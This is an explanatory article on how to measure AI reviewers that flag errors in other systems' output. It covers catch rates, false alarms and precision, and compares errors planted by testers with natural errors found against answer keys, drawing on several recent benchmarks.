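# Seeded and naturally occurring errors in tests of AI reviewers, and why finding natural errors takes gold answers

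## What a test of an AI reviewer measures

An AI reviewer is a model that examines another system's decisions and flags each one as wrong or lets it pass. Organisations turn to such reviewers when machines produce work faster than people can check it. At Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and AI agents were responsible for over 80% of the growth. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes the company's response, a pipeline in which a language model reviews low-risk changes before they enter the code base. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for programs that look for fabricated citations, reports an example from academic publishing. The machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automated checker over the references in its 2026 submissions, rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, and acknowledged a significant number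 of false alarms.

A reviewer can fail by letting a wrong decision through or by flagging a right one, and a test has to count both. The tester therefore needs to know which decisions are wrong, and usually finds out by comparing them with gold answers. A gold answer is one that people accept as correct on grounds independent of both the system being reviewed and the reviewers being tested.

### One reviewer and 1,000 decisions

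Suppose a model decides 1,000 questions and a second model reviews every decision. The tester holds a gold answer to each question and finds that 50 of the decisions are wrong. The reviewer catches 30 of these. It also flags 95 of the 950 right decisions. Four numbers then describe everything that happened:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Right decisions | 95 | 855 | 950 |
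| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The error rate, also called prevalence, is the share of all decisions that are wrong before review, in this example 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Computer scientists usually call it recall and doctors call it sensitivity. The false-alarm rate is the share of right decisions that the reviewer flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged decisions that are wrong, here 30 of 125, or 24%, so whoever handles the flags will look at about four for every real error found.

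The names for these quantities vary between papers. Kim and colleagues use "false-positive rate" for the false-alarm rate as defined above. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, use the same phrase for the share of a reviewer's flags, on papers without planted errors, that a panel of models judges clearly false. That is closer to one minus precision, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

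None of the measures is very informative alone. A reviewer that flags every decision has a perfect catch rate. *FinVerBench* (2026) tested models as checkers of financial statements, and in nine of fourteen complete runs the model flagged at least 95% of the clean statements. In seven of those nine, it flagged all of them. A reviewer can also keep its precision high by rarely flagging anything. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, found that GPT-4, when checking GPT-4's answers on a fact-verification task, had a precision of 100% and a catch rate of 6.8%.

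Overall accuracy is also misleading. The reviewer in the example gives the correct verdict on 885 of the 1,000 decisions, or 88.5%, but a reviewer that passed everything without reading it would score 95%. One remedy is to average the catch rate with the share of right decisions passed, which gives 75% for the example and 50% for the reviewer that passes everything. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, use this average, which they call balanced agreement, to study AI reviewers judging code patches. (Two of the three work for Trust My Bot, which makes a review gate of this kind.) They found that Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5 was more inclined to reject patches at medium effort than at low, but hardly better at telling good patches from bad. It caught 20 of 55 wrong patches instead of 12, but failed to accept 7 of 35 correct ones instead of 2,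 so its balanced agreement rose only from .581 to .582.

### How precision depends on the error rate

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate each come from a single row of the table, so they do not depend on the ratio of wrong decisions to right ones. Precision comes from a column, which mixes the rows, so it does depend on that ratio. If the same reviewer, with the same 60% catch rate and 10% false-alarm rate, checks 1,000 decisions of which half are wrong, it flags 300 of the 500 wrong decisions and 50 of the 500 right ones. Its precision is now 300 of 350, or 86%, even though the reviewer is no better than before.

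Writing *e* for the error rate, *c* for the catch rate and *a* for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{e\,c}{e\,c + (1-e)\,a}$$

Medical statisticians have long known that the share of a test's positive results that are correct depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. *Diagnostic tests 2* (Altman and Bland, 1994), a short note for doctors, gives the example of a liver scan whose positive results were correct 88% of the time in a study where three-quarters of the patients had abnormal livers. If the same scan were used in a clinic where only a quarter of patients had abnormal livers, about 45% of its positive results would be correct.

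They also describe a quicker way to calculate this. The catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio, which is 6 for the reviewer in the example. Before review, the odds that a decision is wrong are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A flag multiplies these odds by 6, giving 6 to 19, which is the same 24% chance that the decision is wrong. If half the decisions are wrong, the odds start at 1 to 1 and a flag raises them to 6 to 1.

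The ratio alone therefore determines which of two reviewers has the higher precision on the same decisions, while the error rate determines whether either is precise enough to use. Kim and colleagues compared citation checkers on a main data set in which 54% of the entries are faulty. GPT-5.1 flagged 83.7% of the faulty entries and 41.1% of the valid ones, which gives a precision of about 71%. At an error rate of 2%, which they consider realistic for a conference, the same two rates give a precision of 4.0%. Only one flag in 25 would then mark a real fabrication, and each flag is an accusation against a named author. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 47.6% of the faulty entries but flagged just 5.0% of the valid ones. Its precision at the 2% error rate is about 16%, the highest of any independent checker in their comparison.

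All of this assumes that the catch rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same when the decisions change, and they may not. Neither rate depends arithmetically on the error rate, but some material can be harder for a reviewer to judge. When Kim and colleagues moved from papers of 2021–2023 to those of 2024–2025, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. They attribute the rise to the model's tendency to flag papers that appeared after its training data ended. Applying a reviewer's test rates to other decisions therefore assumes that the two sets of decisions are alike in more than their error rates.

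### The errors that remain after review

People who rely on the passed decisions, unlike those who handle the flags, want to know how many of the passed decisions are still wrong. In the example, 20 of 875 are wrong, or 2.3%, compared with 5% without a reviewer.

The formula takes only a little counting. Out of *N* decisions, *eN* are wrong. The reviewer misses a share 1 − *c* of them, so *e*(1 − *c*)*N* wrong decisions pass. If the reviewer flags a share *s* of all decisions, (1 − *s*)*N* pass in total. Dividing one by the other removes *N*:

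$$\text{share wrong among passed} = \frac{e\,(1-c)}{1-s}$$

With the numbers above, this is 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.875, or 2.3%. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove the same identity for a slightly different setup, in which a score ranks a model's answers and people review a fixed share of them, starting with the least trusted. They warn that once the error rate and the share reviewed are fixed, the catch rate determines the share of errors among the remaining answers, so improvements in both are the same improvement reported twice.

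They also caution against comparing leftover errors between populations with different error rates. If half the decisions in the example were wrong, the same reviewer would pass 650 decisions, of which 200, or 31%, would be wrong. A reviewer that flagged decisions at random, checking a system with an error rate of 2%, would on average leave 2% of the passed decisions wrong. That is lower than the 2.3% in the example, but only because the system makes fewer errors.

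On the patches that Shen and colleagues studied, Anthropic's larger model Opus 5.5, at medium effort, accepted 26 of 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of 35 correct ones. It therefore caught 53% of the wrong patches with few false alarms. If 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, as they estimate for the project they studied, then 9.1% of the patches that Opus accepts are wrong. Going from one bad patch in six to one in eleven is a modest improvement for a gate meant to keep bad patches out. If half the incoming patches are wrong, about 33% of the accepted patches are wrong.

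The formula covers only passed decisions. What happens to the 125 flagged ones depends on the person who checks them next. If that person corrected all 30 wrong decisions and left the 95 right ones alone, 20 errors would remain in the whole set of 1,000, or 2%. A careless person could leave more errors, or even add some by overturning right decisions because the reviewer had flagged them.

### Where the wrong decisions come from

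At an error rate of 5%, a run of 1,000 decisions contains only 50 wrong ones. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval around the 60% catch rate runs from about 46% to 72%. A more accurate system under review makes the estimate even less precise, because it leaves fewer errors to catch. Testers therefore often get wrong decisions from sources other than an ordinary run.

Testers can seed a paper, which means inserting errors deliberately and recording each one. Zubeldia and colleagues inserted 357 errors into copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and also gave the reviewers an unaltered copy of each paper. The altered copies supply the errors for the upper row of the table, and the unaltered ones test for false alarms. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a benchmark of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, measures catches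 and misses but not false alarms, so it fills only the upper row. In both designs the tester decides how many errors there are, so the error rate is an artefact of the test, as is any precision or leftover share computed directly from it.

Filtering means testing only on cases where the tester already knows the system erred. From the 1,000 decisions, a tester would keep only the 50 wrong ones. Shen and colleagues did something similar with patches that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. They selected patches that had passed a benchmark's own tests but failed a stricter set, and added correct patches for comparison. The errors were natural because the agents made them in the course of the work. But the researchers chose the initial mix of 60 wrong patches and 30 correct ones, and the sample could include only errors that the stricter tests could expose.

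Or the tester can leave the protocol unchanged, let the system do its ordinary task, and take whatever errors occur. The error rate is then the system's own on that task, and precision and the leftover share describe that use without adjustment. How well they describe any other use depends on the task. Kamoi and colleagues collected 900 answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B and had experts judge each one, but they had made the tasks hard enough to produce many mistakes. Between 62% and 81% of the answers were wrong, so a detector that flagged answers at random would have had a precision of 62% to 81%. Some tests contain both planted and natural errors, and the results for the natural ones, called the natural error stratum, then need a separate count. Nobody has a list of the natural errors, so the tester can't fill in the table without gold answers.

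Where an error came from and how the tester knows it is an error are separate questions. Seeding answers both, because the person who planted the error also recorded it, which is probably why people confuse the two. With natural errors, knowing where something came from doesn't establish that it is wrong. The origin of the Django patches was known, but it took the stricter tests to label them wrong. When Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels after collecting the reviews, they changed 11 of them, eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. As a result, the share of wrong patches that Opus accepted at medium effort fell from 55% to 47%, although none of its verdicts had changed.

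A single study can also use both natural and seeded errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5 and ran it over published machine-learning papers. To measure precision, they read 316 of its flags and confirmed 263 (83.2%) as real mistakes. They could not measure the catch rate this way, because the flags did not include the mistakes the checker had missed. They therefore planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that team members had co-written, and the checker found 60.0% of them. The two figures cannot go into one table as they stand, because the precision is for natural errors that experts recognised on reading, while the catch rate is for seeded errors that the researchers had on record.

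A record of planted errors also doesn't cover everything wrong with the material. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) used false claims that an answering model might adopt or avoid, then had models judge the answers for factual errors. If a judge flagged an answer that had avoided the false claim, the scoring counted a false alarm. Human evaluators checked 25 of these cases and found no genuine false alarms. In 22 the judge had found a different, real error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear.

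## Seeding errors

Before AI reviewers existed, researchers tested human referees by sending them manuscripts with planted errors, as Fiona Godlee and colleagues did in 1998 and Sara Schroter and colleagues did in 2008. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) note in *FLAWS*, a benchmark of errors planted in machine-learning papers, that expert reviewers in controlled studies have missed major errors and still recommended accepting the paper. Tests of AI reviewers use the same method, but language models now plant most of the errors and do most of the marking.

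### How a tester plants an error

One of the astrophysics preprints that Zubeldia and colleagues used describes a faster way to analyse gravitational-wave signals. The original text gives a speed-up of about 200 times, from about 13 hours to 4 minutes. An altered version changes the 4 minutes to 6. Thirteen hours divided by 200 is 3.9 minutes, so the altered sentence contradicts itself. A reviewer could notice this without knowing any astrophysics.

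To make an error like this, the tester first chooses an item and checks that it is right. The item can be a sentence in a paper, a line of code or one of the 1,000 decisions in the earlier example. A person or a model then alters it. Zubeldia and colleagues gave a language model a paper's LaTeX source (the marked-up text used to typeset it) and a description of the kind of error they wanted, and asked for a single edit. Xi and colleagues had their models list a paper's main claims and then change whatever passages were needed to undermine each one.

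The tester records the old wording, the new wording, the location and the kind of error. An edit can also make other passages wrong. For instance, changing the stated aim of an algorithm may make a claim elsewhere about its complexity false. Xi and colleagues therefore had a model list every passage that the change affected, and counted a flag on any of them as correct.

The next step is to check that the edit went in cleanly and that it produced an error. Zubeldia and colleagues wrote a program that accepted an edit only if the old text occurred exactly once in the source, the new text was different, the citation keys stayed the same and the edited paper still compiled. None of these conditions tests whether the new text is wrong. In one of their sample errors, the model dropped "Schechter-like" from a statement that a paper uses the Schechter-like parametric model of an earlier paper. The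 shorter statement is vaguer but still true.

Xi and colleagues checked 118 of their planted errors by hand. They judged 53 of the 59 written by Gemini 2.5 Pro to be valid, and 57 of the 59 written by GPT-5. The invalid ones restated an assumption, reframed a simplification or pointed to a limitation that the paper already had.

The reviewer then receives the altered copy without the record. It should not have the original either, which is harder to ensure because the published paper may be in a model's training data. Xi and colleagues chose recent papers to reduce that risk, and Zubeldia and colleagues chose preprints posted after the training cutoffs of all their models. A reviewer with internet access could also look up the original. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, one of the reviewers Zubeldia and colleagues tested, had access to the preprint server that held the originals, but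 according to its logs it never retrieved a paper.

The tester also gives the reviewer unaltered copies to measure false alarms. Finally, the tester compares each report with the record. Reviewers describe errors in their own words, so the comparison takes some judgement, and testers usually leave it to language models. Zubeldia and colleagues used the majority verdict of a panel of three models from different companies. The panel was unanimous in the first round in 93.5% of 4,084 cases. One of the researchers also marked 132 cases from a single paper without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with it on 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a reviewer with a catch that the researcher rejected. The catch rate for that paper was therefore 34.8% by the panel's count and 31.1% by the researcher's.

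Researchers can also plant false claims to test the model that scores the reviews. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, a study of AI code review, Kwon (2026) mixed fabricated claims about the code into the scoring model's input. The model rejected all 12 fabricated claims and kept 11 of 12 real ones.

### Why the altered item is wrong

A tester can seed errors without a full answer key. Any statement that contradicts a right one is wrong, so the tester can create a known error by checking that an item is right and then changing it to contradict the original. To plant 50 errors among the 1,000 decisions, the tester has to find and check 50 right decisions. The other 950 can stay unchecked if the tester only wants to know the catch rate on planted errors.

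Changing a yes-or-no decision always contradicts the original, but changing an open answer may not, because the new answer could also be acceptable. Deleting something is even less certain to create an error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Paul Litvak's psychology benchmark, includes a paper from which he removed the statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. A careful referee might well ask about unreported measures, but nothing left in the paper is false and many honest papers lack such a statement, so this "error" is more a departure from the original than a wrong claim.

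The original also has to be right. Suppose a tester reverses yes-or-no decisions without checking them first, and a share *w* of the originals was wrong. Reversing a wrong decision makes it right, so a share *w* of the supposed errors are now correct. The clean decisions, if they come from the same unchecked pool, contain a share *w* of natural errors. For a reviewer with catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *a*, the test then gives

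$$\text{measured catch rate} = (1-w)\,c + w\,a$$

$$\text{measured false-alarm rate} = (1-w)\,a + w\,c$$

The reviewer in the earlier example caught 60% of wrong decisions and flagged 10% of right ones. If a fifth of the originals were wrong, the tester's incorrect labels would lower the reviewer's measured catch rate to 50% and raise its measured false-alarm rate to 20%.

A planted error in a long document usually remains an error even if the document already contained others. But the reviewer may report an existing error, and Xi and colleagues point out that a model could then lose credit for finding a genuine problem. The risk is greater in their test because a reviewer may return only ten passages, so each existing error it reports takes a place that the planted one could have had.

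Few testers check their original papers line by line. Xi and colleagues relied on peer review, using papers accepted at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. For *PaperAudit-Bench*, another benchmark of planted errors, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) chose papers that had earned an oral presentation at a leading conference, reasoning that these contain relatively few obvious errors. They also warn that a finding may be correct even if it matches no planted error. Litvak did not assess the faults already in his ten papers. Acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is free of errors, since Bianchi and colleagues confirmed 263 mistakes in published machine-learning papers.

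Zubeldia and colleagues used new preprints and dealt afterwards with any errors already in them. They had models or programs classify each clear flag on a clean copy as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous. This is much harder than matching reports to a list of planted errors, where the correlation between any two judges was at least 0.90. For general flags on clean copies, which had no such list, the correlation was between 0.32 and 0.58. The false-alarm figures are therefore less reliable than the catch rates, and the researchers did not check them against human judgments.

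For shorter items, the tester can select originals that are already known to be right. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested how well 50 people could find errors in a model's written reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve 140 problems in six formats, such as a plain chain of steps or a plan followed by its execution, and kept the 27 problems for which all six answers were correct. From nine of these, they made 42 faulty solutions, each with one planted error that they verified by hand.

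The filter has two side effects. A solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step, and a participant who flagged that step in an unaltered solution would appear to raise a false alarm. The surviving problems are also probably easier, since GPT-5 solved them in every format, so the catch rate for errors planted in them may not hold for errors GPT-5 makes on harder problems.

### Catch rates in recent tests

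Zubeldia and colleagues made three altered copies of each paper and put four errors in each copy: one citation error, one numerical error, one mathematical error and one general error, such as a contradiction between methods and results. Across the three copies, each type was subtle once, clear once and blatant once. A subtle citation error might shift a quoted value slightly, while a blatant one might reverse the cited paper's conclusion. Twelve errors per paper would have made 360, but one astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so the total was 357.

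The twelve reviewers included three general-purpose models, which the researchers ran with different prompts. The first prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report. The second, of 471 words, named the four kinds of error to look for and gave brief examples. The third, of almost 6,000 words, also explained in detail how to look for these errors. The table gives the share of planted errors each model caught in the astrophysics papers. The figures in brackets are the share of each model's flags on clean copies that the adjudicators judged false.

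| Model | One sentence | 471 words | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% (8.7%) | 68.9% (17.1%) | 61.3% (3.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% (1.0%) | 52.5% (19.3%) | 53.3% (5.2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% (7.0%) | 20.9% (27.3%) | 37.3% (5.6%) |

With the same one-sentence prompt, the best of the three models caught five times as many errors as the worst. The table also shows why clean copies are useful. GPT-5.5 caught the most errors with the 471-word prompt, but about one in six of the flags it produced on clean copies was false, compared with about one in thirty under the full instructions.

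Skepthical, the researchers' own system built from several companies' models, had the highest catch rate on the astrophysics papers, at 70.6%. On the machine-learning papers it caught 76.7%, while GPT-5.5 with the full instructions caught 81.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two small open models that their developers had trained specifically for reviewing caught less than 3% on either set.

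Xi and colleagues found much lower rates with an earlier generation of models. Their benchmark has 713 paper-error pairs, and each altered paper contains a single planted error. GPT-5 did best. The ten passages it flagged included the error in 39.1% of cases, but it ranked the error first in only 9.0%. The weakest of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 19.8%. The benchmark has no clean copies, so only the limits on the number and length of passages stop a reviewer from gaining by flagging everything.

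On the psychology papers, Litvak found that the best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 planted errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were deletions. GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak does not know how many of the comments that didn't identify planted errors were correct.

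*SciReview* is a benchmark of research texts written by experts. According to its abstract, a domain expert "injects a small set of natural errors" into each text. These are seeded errors by the definitions used here, since "natural" describes how plausible they look. The expert also writes a rationale for each one. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, which put it ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order reversed under a stricter rule that disqualified any run with a false alarm, with GPT-5.4 scoring 10% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 45%.

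### What a seeded catch rate depends on

The results above come from errors that somebody chose, and the choice has a large effect on the detection rate. With the full instructions, GPT-5.5 caught between 73% and 80% of the numerical, mathematical and general errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in the astrophysics papers, but only 18% of the citation errors. Its overall rate was 61%, and would have been about 76% without the citation errors.

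The kinds of error seeded differ greatly between tests. Zubeldia and colleagues used 33 kinds. Litvak sampled evenly from 62 categories, although some are surely more common in real papers than others. Xi and colleagues had no fixed list, but they required every error to undermine a main claim of the paper it was placed in, so their test contains no minor slips. Judging how well seeded errors match those that systems make by themselves requires evidence from natural errors.

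A reviewer can also do better because its prompt or design matches the kinds of error in the test. The 471-word prompt in the table did little more than name the four kinds, and it raised the catch rate of all three models. Outside the test, nobody could list the kinds of error with the same confidence. Skepthical has four modules whose names match the four error types, and Zubeldia and colleagues examined whether this explains its lead. The numerical module's section contained 27 of the 36 numerical errors that Skepthical caught in the astrophysics papers, but the mathematical module's section contained only 7 of the 31 mathematical ones. Most of the mathematical catches came from models reading the whole paper. This is evidence against the matching categories explaining the whole result, but the researchers still chose both the categories and the design of the reviewer.

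People who seed errors also choose how hard to make them. The first version of the psychology benchmark was useless because the models caught nearly everything immediately. Litvak revised it over several rounds, making the errors harder partly by deleting text. GPT-5.5's final score of 71 therefore depends on how hard the errors were when he stopped, as well as on the model's ability. *SciReview* likewise used several frontier models to sort its expert errors into a baseline and a challenging tier.

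Xi and colleagues filtered their seeded errors especially strictly. GPT-5 first wrote 9,154 errors. The researchers had it discard those it considered invalid or too easy, then had it search each altered paper, and they threw out every error it found. They also removed edits that did not fit the source or would not compile, which left 468 errors, about 5%. The same process left 1,287 of the 4,025 errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, or 32%. The benchmark then took one remaining error per paper from each set. A score of 39.1% is therefore a catch rate on errors that the model that wrote them had already failed to find.

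GPT-5 still found 30.9% of its own surviving errors in the main test, where it read a PDF instead of the LaTeX source and the rule for counting a catch was more lenient. Models also vary between attempts, so some errors probably survived the filter only because GPT-5 happened to miss them that time.

The filter may also explain an apparent disagreement between two benchmarks. Tu and colleagues had eight models plant errors in the same 46 papers and found GPT-5's errors the easiest to detect. Reviewers caught 62% of them on average, compared with 43% of Grok 4's. In the test by Xi and colleagues, GPT-5's errors were harder to find than Gemini's. Xi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may have filtered out more of the easy ones. If so, readers can infer little about how difficult errors are from which model wrote them unless they also know how the errors were selected.

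Severity labels such as "subtle" and "blatant" do not reliably show how hard an error is to catch. Zubeldia and colleagues found that most reviewers caught more errors as severity rose, but general errors did not follow this pattern. On the astrophysics papers, the more capable reviewers caught 54% of the subtle general errors, 41% of the clear ones and 69% of the blatant ones. The subtle ones included typos, which are minor but easy to spot, while the clear ones included references to evidence that did not exist. A test that treats severity as difficulty will therefore give misleading results about which errors a reviewer can catch.

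Editing can leave traces that make an error easier to find. A natural mistake may run consistently through a paper because the authors believed it, whereas an edit in one place often contradicts the text around it. Many of the numerical errors in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues create such contradictions. One changes 14 galaxies to 140 in the abstract and leaves 14 in the body. A reviewer that compares numbers will catch this error, but comparing them won't reveal a number that is wrong everywhere. Xi and colleagues let their models change several passages so that the altered paper would remain coherent, and the *SciReview* protocol rules out errors that break a text's internal coherence.

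The model that planted the error might also leave a trace in its writing style. Tu and colleagues found that reviewers were often more precise on errors written by the same model as the reviewer. They tentatively attribute this to shared biases or to some overlap between how a model writes errors and how it detects them. Xi and colleagues excluded cases where a model reviewed its own errors when they ranked their reviewers.

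Finally, the precision of a catch rate depends on how many different errors the test contains. Running a reviewer several times on the same few errors adds little information. Kwon compared versions of an AI code-review pipeline on eight pieces of code with planted defects, running each version three times. A version that reviewed the code twice found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, while one that reviewed it once found it in 14. A standard test that treats the 24 runs as independent gives a p-value of 0.017, which researchers would normally report as significant.

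But the runs were not independent. Kwon ran three versions of the pipeline and one external tool on the eight cases, and in 21 of the 32 combinations the reviewer found the defect in all three runs or in none. Counting by case, the two-pass version did better on five, worse on none and equally well on three. If there were no real difference, the chance that the same version would do better on all five is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, so the result is no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

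Statisticians express the loss of information with a simple formula. If a test has *n* cases, *m* runs of each and a correlation *ρ* between runs of the same case, then the results are worth about

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n\,m}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

independent runs. With eight cases, three runs and a correlation of 0.5, the 24 runs are worth 12. Even an unlimited number of runs would be worth no more than 16, because the formula approaches *n*/*ρ* as *m* grows. Kwon concludes that settling the comparison would take 12 to 25 cases, and that more runs of the same eight would not do it. Litvak had a similar experience when he ran the general-purpose models three times on his psychology papers, since the repeats turned up no additional errors.

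Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much a reviewer varies. Two of Kwon's versions used identical prompts in their first round, but one found the defect in 15 of 24 runs and the other in 20. That gap of five is larger than the gain of two or three that Kwon measured from adding a second round within the same run.

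## Filtering for known mistakes

Filtering takes errors from decisions that the system has already made, so the errors are natural rather than seeded. The tester keeps only the wrong decisions, which requires a way to recognise them. The test leaves out any errors that the tester fails to recognise and includes any right decisions that the tester mistakes for errors.

If a method could recognise every error without flagging anything correct, it would be a perfect reviewer, and there would be little reason to test another one. In practice, testers compare decisions with an answer key, collect errors that people have already reported, or look for questions on which models disagree.

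### Mismatches with an answer key

A tester with an answer key can keep every decision that differs from the key. If the key is right throughout, this picks out exactly the 50 wrong decisions among the 1,000 in the earlier example. But keys contain mistakes too. Suppose that 3% of the key's answers are wrong, and that the system is no more likely to err on those questions than on any others. On average, the 1,000 questions then divide like this:

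| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 921.5 | 28.5 |
| System wrong | 48.5 | 1.5 |

The filter selects the 48.5 questions where only the system is wrong and the 28.5 where only the key is wrong. It also selects the 1.5 where both are wrong, provided that their wrong answers differ. That makes 78.5 supposed errors, and in 28.5 of them, or 36%, the system was right. (On yes-or-no questions two wrong answers are always the same, so the filter selects 77 and the share is 37%.)

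Writing *e* for the system's error rate and *k* for the key's, and assuming that two wrong answers always differ, the formula is

$$\text{share of selected decisions that are right} = \frac{k\,(1-e)}{k\,(1-e)+e}$$

The share grows as the system improves, because the system makes fewer real errors while the number of mistakes in the key stays the same. With the same key, the share is 11% for a system that gets 20% of questions wrong and 75% for one that gets 1% wrong.

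These mislabelled cases lower the measured catch rate, so even a reviewer that never made a mistake would score only 64%. The reviewer in the earlier example, which flags 60% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones, would flag about 33 of the 78.5, or 42%.

The independence assumption is a simplification, because key writers and systems may get the same difficult questions wrong. Fewer of the selected decisions would then be right. If the system were wrong on 10 of the 30 questions where the key is wrong, instead of 1.5, the share of selected decisions that are right would fall from 36% to 29%. A system may also have learned the key's mistakes from its training data. Its wrong answer then matches the key's, and the filter misses a real error.

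A severe example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public Python projects. Its answer key is a set of tests, and a model's code counts as right if it passes them all. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

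In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a valid solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that was not in the description. One problem describes a single bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

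OpenAI had tried to remove such faults when it built the benchmark in 2024, with three experts reviewing every candidate problem. Even if the 362 problems outside the audit are all sound, about 16% of the benchmark is faulty. Among the problems that o3 had trouble with, the share is 59.4%, more than three times as high. This figure differs slightly in what it measures from the 36% calculated above, because it counts faulty problems, and a model can also submit wrong code to a faulty problem. But a tester who treated every rejected solution to these problems as an error would be relying on a faulty problem more than half the time.

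Physicists found an even larger share of false errors in their own field. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, audited 250 questions, taken from four benchmarks, on which the scoring had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. They attributed 143 of these failures to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the scoring and only 12 to the model. One scoring program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. The auditors looked for faults in the question first, so the model may also have made mistakes in some of the 143 cases. Still, a test of reviewers built from these 250 cases would have had only 12 confirmed errors.

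*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a similar pattern on older benchmarks that models have almost mastered. On most of them, bad questions or labels caused more than half of the apparent errors, as expected from the formula when *e* is small.

Some testers keep only the cases that many models get wrong, which concentrates the key's faults further. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Other researchers had since relabelled its 50,000 validation images, and by their labels 11.1% of the original ones were wrong. Among the images that one standard classifier got wrong, the share was 28%. Among those that all 66 classifiers in the main comparison got wrong, it was 61%. Guo uses the formula

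$$\theta = \frac{\pi\,c}{f}$$

where *θ* is the share of wrong labels among the selected images, *π* is their share in the whole collection, *f* is the share of all images selected and *c* is the share of wrongly labelled images selected. (This *c* is not the reviewer's catch rate.) A stricter filter reduces both *c* and *f*, but it reduces *f* faster. Guo's figures imply that about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images defeated all 66 classifiers, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

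One remedy is to recheck the selected cases, which takes much less work than rechecking the whole key. Among 5,735 images that at least 50 of the classifiers got wrong, Guo found 444 that showed only their labelled class according to two separate relabellings. Other models identified 44% of these correctly, compared with 22% before the check, so the verified images were still hard. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab use the pattern of models' answers to choose which questions to recheck first. A question looks suspicious if, for instance, models that do well overall tend to fail it while weaker ones pass. On nine benchmarks, experts confirmed that up to 84% of the questions selected this way were faulty.

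Rechecking does not always settle who is right. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collected 319 medical exam questions, 255 of which a version of GPT-4 had answered wrongly according to the exam's key. Two doctors answered each question without seeing the key, taking a median of 29 minutes per question. For 97 questions, neither doctor gave the key's answer. Those questions may have been too hard, the key may have been wrong, or the doctors' answers may have differed because the exam was American and most of them were trained in British practice. The researchers left these 97 questions out of their main results.

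Knowing about the filter may also influence the human checkers. For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues told the doctors that the model did poorly on this set. The one doctor who answered every question then agreed with the key 57.6% of the time, up from 45.6%, and agreed with the model less often. The other doctors' answers showed no significant change.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

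Filtering with an answer key that contains only final answers misses any error that leaves the final answer right. This does no harm if the reviewer only has to judge whether the answer is right, but if it has to judge the reasoning, the test will leave out these errors.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 step-by-step solutions that three models wrote to 79 hard physics questions, with no planted errors. Physicists checked most of the solutions for a first false step, two language models separately checked all of them, and the lead author resolved the differences. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but contained a real error. A filter that compared final answers would find 83 of the 107 faulty solutions (78%) and miss the 24 that had the right answer.

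Most of the 24 errors did little damage. Eight were in lines of thought that the model dropped or later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the answer. The other two undermined the argument for the answer. One was on a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity.

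The labels are also uncertain. The physicists and the language models agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79.3% of cases, and the lead author had to set the label for 16 of the 24. The flaws may be more serious in other subjects. Most of the reasoning flaws that *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) records in models' solutions to mathematical olympiad problems are logical fallacies or guesses.

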